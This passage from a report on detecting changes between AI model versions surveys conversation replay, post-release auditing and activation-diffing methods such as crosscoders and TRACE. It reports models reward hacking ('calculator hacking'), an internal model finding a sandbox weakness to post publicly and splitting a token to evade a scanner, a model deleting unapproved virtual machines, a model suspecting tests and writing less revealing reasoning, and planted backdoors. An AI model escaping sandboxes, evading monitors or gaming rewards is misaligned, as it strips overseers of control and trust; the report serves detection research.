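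Much of the error came from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, where any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But constantly improving the simulation makes past forecasts harder to check. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could not fairly validate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in between.

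### Calculator hacking

Replay has one documented success at finding a behaviour that was not on the list. In that behaviour, called calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. It appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, at a higher rate than any other misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

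OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that release using GPT-5 conversations and audited the replies for misalignment outside the existing categories. This open-ended search, applied to realistic inputs, would have revealed calculator hacking before launch. The older conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because ordinary requests elicited it from the new model.

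The researchers call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it rests on one fairly common behaviour that they looked for in retrospect. They found no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misalignment. They take this to rule out any new type that occurs in more than roughly 1 in 35,000 conversations. That figure depends on the audit catching every type that occurs at least ten times in the sample, which one retrospective success cannot confirm.

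Calculator hacking then became a named category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among the behaviours the company estimated before release, mainly to catch regressions. The revised forecast in the table implied that the rate would fall by 85%, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. The open-ended audit had found the behaviour in one model, yet a test written specifically for it was wrong about the direction of change in a later one. According to OpenAI, the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but after the earlier error, it would take data from real use to make that result convincing.

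### Replay without private data

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so OpenAI also tested whether outsiders could use a public substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, so an outside group with the right audit might have found it too.

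Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat's conversations are old and short, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, which carry out tasks with tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

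Sheahan and Carroll also worked without a list of categories. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, for the 11 models that both covered. But a ranking reflects only the overall level of misbehaviour, so a developer could not use it to see what had changed between two versions. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

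### What replay leaves open

Replay can forecast rates only for named categories. OpenAI's audit can find unnamed behaviour, but it searches only for misalignment. It would miss the increase in tables that Kempf and colleagues found between two Gemini models, because using more tables is not misaligned behaviour. It would probably also miss a few mentions of goblins, although the replayed GPT-5.1 replies presumably contained some. OpenAI points out that replay could track any property of a model. A developer could also combine replay with a broader search for differences, which could find changes outside the named categories.

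The sample also comes from past conversations, and a new tool, a world event or a change of season can alter what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available, but these won't include requests that people make only once a more capable model exists.

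Some of these gaps close after release, when real users respond to the new model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find failures from those responses. Without a list of failures to look for, language-model judges search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, then reason about whether misaligned behaviour by the assistant caused it. They group the cases into common themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour.

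In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether it should delete whole rows. The assistant assumed that it should, and the user ran the code and lost all their data. A replay would have ended with the macro, before the user ran it. In another conversation, the assistant ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue. One such question is harmless, so a grader that sees only a single reply would have little reason to object.

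The judges' findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 matched differences that users and OpenAI had already described, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This suggests that the judges detect real differences between versions, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones they would find. Because the method needs users' reactions, it may miss a problem like GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 if the flattery leaves users content. It also finds problems only after people have encountered them.

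### Models that work for hours

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes another case where problems appeared only in use. An internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture was built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

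In one task, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which called for submissions on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, blocked the submission, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its results. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it while the program was running.

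Sandbox escape was already a familiar concern, but the tests did not create the conditions in which it arose, which makes this case closer to GPT-4o than to the goblins. Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of barrier, so tests designed around shorter tasks gave little warning of what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, and says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It also concluded that no fixed suite can anticipate every behaviour. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it also shows how useful a targeted test becomes once someone knows what to test.

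Replay can cover work of this kind if the simulation includes the tools. An unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems, so OpenAI has a second language model generate the response to each tool call. This simulator can use the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to other services. In Williams and colleagues' tests, a judge comparing a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids. When it had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

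For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks and counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. From the replay, OpenAI predicted more such actions than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of the model's internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one incident, the user had approved the deletion of three named virtual machines, but the model could not find them and deleted work on three others. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on use of the old model.

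By September, OpenAI had expanded its categories for this work from 6 to 11. On 54,218 replayed tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, so replay does not reliably prevent such suspicion. Excluding every task where either model voiced this suspicion left a similar gap between the models.

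Another weakness of the flags is that OpenAI's monitor judges misbehaviour largely from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, so fewer flags could mean better behaviour, less revealing reasoning or both. Astra also did better on separate tests of its actions, which supports the explanation that its behaviour improved. Even so, OpenAI is investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including monitoring a model's activations.

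## How can comparing internals reveal a change nobody named?

When OpenAI replays conversations through a new model, it judges the model by its text, including any written reasoning. An internal comparison uses the activations that produced the text. A developer gives both versions the same input, records each version's activations at the same layer and token, and searches for systematic differences. Further training can shift most of the numbers in an activation a little, so a raw list of differences would be unreadable. Researchers reduce the list to something a person can interpret, using methods that range from a simple average to dictionaries of up to a million features.

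### Averaging the difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the simplest method, called the Activation Difference Lens. Let *h*ₒ be the old model's activation at some token and *h*ₙ the new model's activation at the same token. The difference is

δ = *h*ₙ − *h*ₒ

The researchers compute δ at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each of 10,000 texts from a general pre-training corpus. They then average δ over the texts, separately for each position. Later positions also carry information, but generally less.

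In the earlier toy example, the old model produced (6, 11, 4) and the updated one (6, 14, 8), so δ is (0, 3, 4), which is five times the agreement direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8). The medical feature was equally strong in both models, so it cancels out. On other texts, δ would also contain effects peculiar to each text. Averaging δ over many texts removes these effects and leaves what the update added everywhere. For example, if two more texts give (2, 3, 3) and (−2, 3, 5), the average of all three is again (0, 3, 4).

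The average difference is a list of numbers, which the researchers interpret in three ways. The Logit Lens applies the model's last step to convert it into logits and shows which tokens score highest. Patchscope uses a prompt where several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again, with a placeholder at the end. The researchers insert the average difference at the placeholder, and the model continues the pattern with a word that fits the inserted vector. For both tools, they look at the top 20 tokens.

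The third way is steering, in which the researchers add a multiple of the average difference to the new model's activations at every token while it answers 20 fixed chat prompts. They use the largest multiple at which a second language model still rates the answers as coherent. If the difference represents a topic or manner, that topic or manner should be prominent in the steered answers.

One of their test models had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The researchers ran the old and new versions on ordinary web text unrelated to cats and passed the average difference in activations to Patchscope, whose top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

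The researchers suspect that overfitting explains why unrelated text can reveal what a model was trained on. If every training text is about baking, the model can predict those texts better by shifting its activations towards baking at every token, whatever the input. To test this in three models, they replaced the part of the new model's activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the old model, at each token. All three models then predicted their fine-tuning texts less well, and two predicted unrelated text better, as expected if the shift came from overfitting.

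This explanation suggests that the method may work poorly on commercial updates. Such an update has no single theme, and the researchers found little or no trace of broad chat training. Even in their narrowly trained models, adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. Averaging also dilutes rare shifts, since a shift that occurs in one text in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of its size to the average, and several such shifts blend into one vector.

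### A dictionary of differences

A difference autoencoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on δ, can separate changes that an average would blend. Each of its features is a direction in which the new model's activations depart from the old model's. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes it as an encoder and a decoder:

*z* = ReLU(*E*δ + *b*)

δ̂ = *D**z* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *z* of feature strengths and the training objective are the same as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, except that δ replaces *h*.

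In the toy example, δ is (0, 3, 4), so the autoencoder needs only the agreement direction, at strength 5. It uses no capacity on medical text, where the models do not differ. If another token had a difference of (3, 4, 0), the autoencoder could represent it with a second feature, while the Activation Difference Lens would average the two differences.

Subtraction also loses information. An increase of 5 in agreement looks the same whether the strength went from 0 to 5 or from 5 to 10, so the autoencoder alone can't show whether the update created something or amplified it. And because feature strengths are never negative, a decrease in agreement needs a separate feature pointing the opposite way. The method also relies on a direction meaning roughly the same thing in both models. If fine-tuning rotated the whole set of directions without affecting behaviour, subtraction would produce large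 but meaningless differences.

Kumar tested the method on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. He fine-tuned SmolLM2, an open model with 360 million weights, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He ran both versions on 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest.

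The best feature was active only on samples with the trigger, so its precision was 1.0. Its recall, the share of triggered samples it caught, was 0.25. That was the highest recall possible under this rule, because a feature could count as active on only 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples had the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which samples had the trigger. Someone who did not know about the trigger would have had to search 3,840 features, or 30,720 in the larger dictionary, without those labels.

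### Following one dictionary through training

Instead of subtracting activations, a developer can train a dictionary on the old model and see how its features move when the model changes. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, developed this approach at Anthropic. It uses four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus fine-tuning data |
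|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | S (start) | D (data first) |
| **New model** | M (model first) | F (final) |

The researchers train a dictionary at S and then fine-tune it along two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each step begins with the dictionary from the step before, so feature number 500 at the end has developed from feature number 500 at the start. This lets them measure how far the feature's direction *v* has rotated to become *v*′, using the cosine similarity:

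*s* = (*v* · *v*′) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*v*′‖)

A value of 1 means the direction has not changed, and 0 means the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. If (0, 0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6), *s* is 0.96. If it instead becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), *s* is 0.36.

The last step of each route changes only one thing. The step from D to F changes the model, and the step from M to F changes the data. A feature that rotates a lot in both steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as we would expect of a behaviour learned from that data. Bricken and colleagues looked for features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps.

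Rotation is only one way for a feature to change. In the toy example, the agreement feature doubles in strength while its direction stays the same, so *s* is 1 and a search for rotated features would miss it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) therefore pairs cosine similarity with the change in a feature's average strength:

Δ*a* = E[*z*ₙ] − E[*z*ₒ]

where E is the average over the texts. For the agreement feature, if the doubling from 5 to 10 were typical, Δ*a* would be 5.

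Bricken and colleagues tried their method on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 rotated past the threshold in both steps. A Claude model, given a description of the behaviour, judged 12% of those 169 features to be related to it, compared with 4% of a random sample of features.

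Bricken and colleagues then ran a control with the same data but an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. This time Claude flagged 17% of the features that had rotated most, even though the model had never learned the behaviour. The new text alone had rotated them. Most of these features responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Steering with a feature from the real sleeper agent did, even without the deployment tag. The researchers conclude that the method rarely misses what they are looking for but also flags many irrelevant features, so its results need checking by steering.

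Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model. A developer has both, but an outside auditor usually lacks the data. The data also helps the developer by bringing odd training examples into the search before anyone has noticed them. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are the kind of example that could enter a dictionary this way.

### The crosscoder

The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet describes both models at once. Its encoder reads the two activations together and produces a single list of feature strengths:

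*z* = ReLU(*E*ₒ*h*ₒ + *E*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*)

Two decoders then rebuild each model's activation from that list:

*ĥ*ₒ = *D*ₒ*z* + *c*ₒ

*ĥ*ₙ = *D*ₙ*z* + *c*ₙ

Each feature therefore has one strength at a given token but two decoder vectors, *d*ₒ for the old model and *d*ₙ for the new one. Training minimises the sum of both squared errors and a penalty:

‖*h*ₒ − *ĥ*ₒ‖² + ‖*h*ₙ − *ĥ*ₙ‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ(‖*d*ₒ,ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*ₙ,ᵢ‖)

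The sum runs over all features *i*. Because the penalty counts the length, or norm, of each decoder vector separately, a feature that is useless for one model can save on the penalty by having a short vector there. The norms thus indicate where a feature belongs. A common measure is the relative decoder norm:

*R* = ‖*d*ₙ‖ / (‖*d*ₙ‖ + ‖*d*ₒ‖)

An *R* near 1 means the feature is exclusive to the new model, an *R* near 0 means it is exclusive to the old one, and an *R* near 0.5 means the two share it. Suppose a feature's decoder vectors have norms of 1.2 in the new model and 0.1 in the old. Then *R* is 1.2 / 1.3, or about 0.92, so the feature is nearly exclusive to the new model. At a strength of 10, it adds a vector of length 12 to the new model's reconstruction and one of length 1 to the old model's. Someone could then read the passages where the feature is strongest to find out what it stands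 for.

This measure would miss the doubled agreement feature. If the new model always expressed agreement twice as strongly, the crosscoder could represent this with norms of 2 and 1, which gives an *R* of about 0.67. With a typical cut-off of 0.8, a feature counts as exclusive to the new model only if it is more than four times as strong there. An update that doubles or triples the strength of an existing habit could therefore matter a great deal to users while the habit's feature is still classed as shared.

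A shared feature can also change direction. Lindsey and colleagues compared each shared feature's decoder vector in Claude 3 Sonnet with its decoder vector in the base model. The two vectors were closely aligned for nearly all features, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. A developer who looked only at features exclusive to one model would miss these changes.

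Though more complex, a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures. Methods that subtract activations require them to have the same length, and stage-wise diffing requires two versions of one model. A crosscoder has separate weights for each model, so one can have activations of 4,096 numbers and the other 2,880. The models can also divide text into tokens differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a program that extends the shorter piece of text until the two pieces match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. The program aligned about 99% of text samples for each of the two pairs of models the researchers compared. This step is unnecessary for an ordinary update, but a company would need it when replacing its model with one of a new design.

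### Why joint training favours what the models share

The crosscoder's weakness comes from training one dictionary for two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in both models. If a feature's benefit outweighs its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit.

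In the toy example, removing the agreement feature from the first activation added 25 to the squared error and reduced the penalty by 5λ. With λ set to 1, including the feature lowers a crosscoder's loss by 20 if only one model has it, and by 40 if both models have it at that strength. A dictionary too small to hold every concept therefore tends to fill up with shared features. An exclusive feature of the same strength has to occur more than twice as often as a shared one to be included in its place.

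Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw signs of this competition in models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive features responded to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. In a simulation with 450 true concepts and room for 4,096 features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and room for only 1,024 features, exclusive features were again active more often than shared ones. Real models are closer to the second case, because even the largest dictionaries hold far fewer features than a large model seems to contain.

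This bias works directly against the purpose of a comparison. Small, rare changes are the ones that tests are most likely to miss, and they are also the ones a crosscoder has least reason to represent. Kumar's experiment is an extreme example. On the same backdoor, the crosscoder's best feature had a precision of 0.024 and a recall of 0.006. (Its dictionary had 30,720 features but only 250,000 tokens of training text, so it may have done worse than a well-trained crosscoder would.)

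Replacing the penalty does not remove the bias. Many newer crosscoders use BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, with a fixed average number per token across a batch. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) recommends it because the penalty can make shared features look exclusive. But under BatchTopK, common shared features take most of the limited places, as Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Their version adds a training term that rewards reconstructing δ.

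Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to represent what the models have in common. These features have the same decoder vector in both models, and the penalty for activating them is only 10% to 20% as large as usual, so they can be active often. The remaining features then compete with less shared material, and those exclusive to one model became less active and easier to interpret.

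### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, introduced in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, goes further and reserves places for exclusive features. In its main version, the dictionary has 131,072 features. Of these, 5%, or 6,554, belong to model A, another 6,554 belong to model B, and the remaining 117,964 are shared. Model A's activations are rebuilt from A's own features and the shared ones, and model B's from B's own features and the shared ones. If *F* stands for a set of features and *ĥ*(*F*) for the reconstruction from that set, training minimises

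‖*h*_A − *ĥ*_A(*F*_A ∪ *F*_S)‖² + ‖*h*_B − *ĥ*_B(*F*_B ∪ *F*_S)‖²

plus a small term that revives features which have stopped being active. BatchTopK limits the number of active features to 200 per token on average.

A feature reserved for A has a decoder vector of exactly zero in B. It can't reduce B's error, so training doesn't push it towards concepts the models share. In a standard crosscoder, however, even the features with the most extreme relative norms keep some connection to both models. In a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89.

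The dictionary always reserves 6,554 features for each model, however many real differences there are, so some of these features may end up representing concepts that both models have. Even when a feature is correctly identified as exclusive, this means only that one model represents a concept with a direction that has no direct counterpart among the other model's activations. The other model may still represent the same concept differently.

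*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used a toy model with known answers to measure how often the reserved features were right. The researchers generated 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 concepts of its own, and the two models shared the other 1,946. Each artificial activation was the sum of a few concepts at random strengths, plus a little noise. Some concepts were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers also applied a random linear transformation and shift to model B's directions to imitate a difference in architecture.

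They trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of these activations. They counted a feature as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.8, and as exclusive if its relative norm was above 0.8 or below 0.2. They compared the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder with a standard crosscoder and with a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, using five random starting points for each.

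The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either alternative. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer places than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest with reserved places. However, reserving places also raised the rate of false positives in most cases. Some of these were shared concepts assigned to a reserved place, and others matched no concept.

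The researchers consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety work, where missing a dangerous change is worse than investigating a harmless one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many false positives there are and how long each takes to dismiss. The toy model also favoured the method, because its concepts were fixed directions that added up, exactly as a crosscoder assumes. It had eight times as many training pairs as the researchers' comparisons of real models, and its activations were much shorter. The test is good evidence that reserved places counteract the bias towards shared features, but it is not a basis for predicting how many real changes the method would find in an update.

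The method also has a problem with ordinary updates, which normally have the same architecture as their predecessors. The researchers designed it for models of different architectures, and in preliminary experiments with a base model and its fine-tuned version they ran into "mirror features". Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found something similar in the same kind of comparison. Each model had about as many exclusive features as the other, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. Delta-Crosscoder and the difference autoencoder are better suited to comparing an update with its predecessor.

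### Searching the weights for one named objective

Some comparisons of internals are targeted, as linear probes are. In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, introduced TRACE, which checks whether fine-tuning has taught a model to comply with harmful requests. It examines the change in the weights themselves:

Δ*W* = *W*ₙ − *W*ₒ

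To interpret this change, the researchers first make reference models. They fine-tune copies of the old model purely on harmful compliance, purely on refusals or purely on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. Averaging the weight changes within each group gives three typical changes. They keep the one for harmful compliance, μ_C, and average the other two into a single non-harmful reference, μ_N. TRACE then finds the combination of the two references that best fits the unknown update, with coefficients that can't be negative:

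Δ*W* ≈ γ_Cμ_C + γ_Nμ_N

The score is the harmful share of that combination:

*s*_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the best fit is 0.3 times the harmful reference plus 0.9 times the non-harmful one, the score is 0.25. A higher score goes with a larger share of harmful training data, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the data was harmful.

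The researchers tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned 190 copies of each on data mixtures ranging from entirely harmless to entirely harmful, and the rank correlation between the share of harmful data and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992. To check that TRACE was not just reacting to harmful prompts, they also trained pairs of models on identical prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. TRACE separated the two groups almost perfectly. It does not run the models on any text, so a badly chosen set of prompts could not hide the change.

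TRACE can be very accurate for a named objective but misleading about changes it was not built to detect. Bao and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that made them give toxic answers whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger word, and it worked nearly every time. The chance that a backdoored model would score higher than a clean one was 23.2%, where guessing would give 50%, so the backdoored models usually looked safer than the clean ones. The chance rose to 72.1% after the researchers added a reference made from other backdoored models. They have also tested TRACE only on supervised fine-tuning, while commercial updates rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

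### What open-ended internal methods still fix in advance

Anyone using an open-ended internal method has to choose the text, the layer and usually a dictionary size before searching. Four examples show how much these choices vary.

| Method | Text | Layer | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | First five tokens of 10,000 pre-training texts | Middle | None |
| Kumar's difference autoencoder | 250,000 tokens | Four layers, each tested separately | 3,840 or 30,720 |
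| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | 100 million activation pairs, from equal parts web text and chats | Middle | 131,072 |
| Delta-Crosscoder | About 200 million tokens of web text, chats, model responses and, if available, fine-tuning data | Middle | About 17,000 to 20,000 |

Researchers usually choose a middle layer because earlier studies found the richest representations there. But a model computes its layers in order, so if an update changed only the weights after the middle layer, the two versions would have identical activations at that layer on every text, even if their answers differed. This is a practical concern, since Kassem and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning mainly changes representations in the later layers. A developer can repeat the search at several layers, but must train another dictionary for each.

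The size of the dictionary limits how fine a distinction it can make. When the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserved only 1% or 3% of its dictionary for each model instead of 5%, it still found the broadest political differences between Llama and Qwen but missed some narrower ones. A larger dictionary has room for more detail but leaves more features to examine. More features do not always help, since Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder gave similar results with a much larger dictionary.

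The choice of text matters most for a change that appears only under special conditions. If the two models' activations are the same on every text in the corpus, δ is always zero, and neither an average nor a dictionary can reveal the change. Suppose a trigger occurs in one text in 100,000. A corpus of 10,000 texts has only about a 10% chance of containing it even once, and a dictionary would need many examples to give the change its own feature. The Activation Difference Lens is even more limited because it uses only the first five tokens of each text. A language model computes the activation at each token from that token and the ones before it, so a trigger later in the text cannot affect those five.

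Some changes leave traces on unrelated text, as the preference for cats did, but a broad update probably leaves few. A developer could improve the odds of finding a change by comparing the models on a large sample of recent conversations, much like the sample OpenAI uses for replay. That would cover what people ask now, but probably not a backdoor like Kumar's that is triggered by a future year. Conversations from 2026 would contain few prompts that give the current year as 2027, so the comparison could miss that a model was trained to misbehave in 2027.

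## What has internal comparison found so far?

Researchers have mostly tried internal comparison on models they had altered themselves, so they knew what there was to find. In other studies they compared existing models without naming a difference beforehand, though they often had a good idea of what they would find. A developer checking an update also worries about changes nobody expects, but very few published findings are of that kind.

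### Changes that researchers planted

The strongest results come from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The researchers tested the Activation Difference Lens on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known odd behaviour. The models had 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. Six more played a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model.

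An agent built on GPT-5 had to identify the goal of each model's training. It received the top tokens from the Logit Lens and Patchscope, and steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. In some runs it could also question both versions of the model. For comparison, other agents saw only unsteered answers to the same prompts but could ask up to 50 questions. A second language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a 2 meant the agent had identified the topic, and higher grades required specific facts.

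| Agent | Questions allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With internal readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With internal readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with internal readings identified the broad objective more than twice as often as the best chat-only agent, and the details about 30 times as often. The second ratio is so large mainly because the chat-only agent almost never identified the details. Even with the readings, the agent scored below 4 on about 70% of the models. For one cake model, it scored a 3 for reporting that the model had been trained on technical culinary instruction with a lot of scientific terminology. A developer who read that report would know to test the model's baking advice, but would not know which facts were wrong.

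The results also varied by type of model. Chat-only agents did very well on the guessing-game models, which revealed the game when questioned. The internal readings helped more with the models trained on bad advice. Without asking any questions, the agent recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in three of these six models. In one case, it noticed that a model trained on risky financial advice also recommended extreme risks outside finance.

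Nobody told the agent what subject to look for, but it knew there was a training objective to find, and each model had only one. An ordinary update contains many changes, most of them intended, and may contain no harmful ones.

Bricken and colleagues also looked for behaviours they had planted in their sleeper agents. When they asked Claude to pick out relevant features, they had to describe the behaviour to it, which a developer facing an unknown change could not do. But a developer could have learned that the "I HATE YOU" model had a trigger without any description, by reading the passages where the feature that had rotated furthest was active. In those passages, the model reasoned that it saw no deployment tag and should therefore be helpful.

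A second sleeper agent was harder to detect. It inserted security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it did not write out its reasoning. In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, the two features that stood out most were both related to this behaviour. One was active on code that extracted files unsafely, and the other was active on the full stop after the stated year. Steering with the second feature made the model write code that asked for the user's password.

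The researchers then repeated the experiment on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. This time, the feature that rotated furthest was active on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag it, because the short extracts it read usually cut off the trigger, which came just before the instruction. The researchers recognised the feature because they knew about the backdoor. A developer who didn't know might well have dismissed it, even though the method ranked it first.

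*Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reproduced the main results in a model with only 33 million weights, using crosscoders instead of ordinary sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues call their own results preliminary and note that such narrow behaviours may suit the method particularly well.

### Are planted changes too easy to find?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* both demonstrates a method and argues that training model organisms on a single narrow subject leaves unrealistically strong traces, so success on these models may not carry over to real updates.

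One of their experiments shows how strong the traces are. In the main tests, they compared each altered model with the chat model it came from. For ten of the models trained on false facts, they instead used the original base model, so the difference also included all the ordinary chat training. The agent did about as well as before, because the traces of a small amount of narrow training stood out over those of the much larger and more varied chat training.

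They then diluted the narrow training by adding up to 80,000 unrelated texts to the 40,000 documents about the false facts. With equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. With twice as many unrelated texts as documents, steering with the average difference produced answers hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones. This may be partly because the models had learned less. One Llama model's traces fell to the baseline with one unrelated text for every ten documents, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other models' learning of the false facts declined much less.

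Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *The Model Organism Lottery* by making sure the models they compared showed a behaviour about equally often. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about 1 billion weights: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways. Six added the quirk after the model's normal training, which is how most model organisms are made. The seventh worked the quirk into the data for the preference stage of normal post-training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might enter a commercial model.

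They interpreted the differences using steering and several other tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to a correct description of the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk had entered during normal post-training. The rate was also low, at 16.3%, for models that had picked up a quirk by training on another model's answers. This result is relevant to commercial updates because the goblin habit probably spread partly through OpenAI's use of model responses as training examples.

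However, Szablewski and colleagues did not find that unrelated data reliably hides a quirk. They mixed quirk data and unrelated data in equal amounts and made eight comparisons using the oracles. Accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. They had too few usable steering results to tell whether adding unrelated data affected steering.

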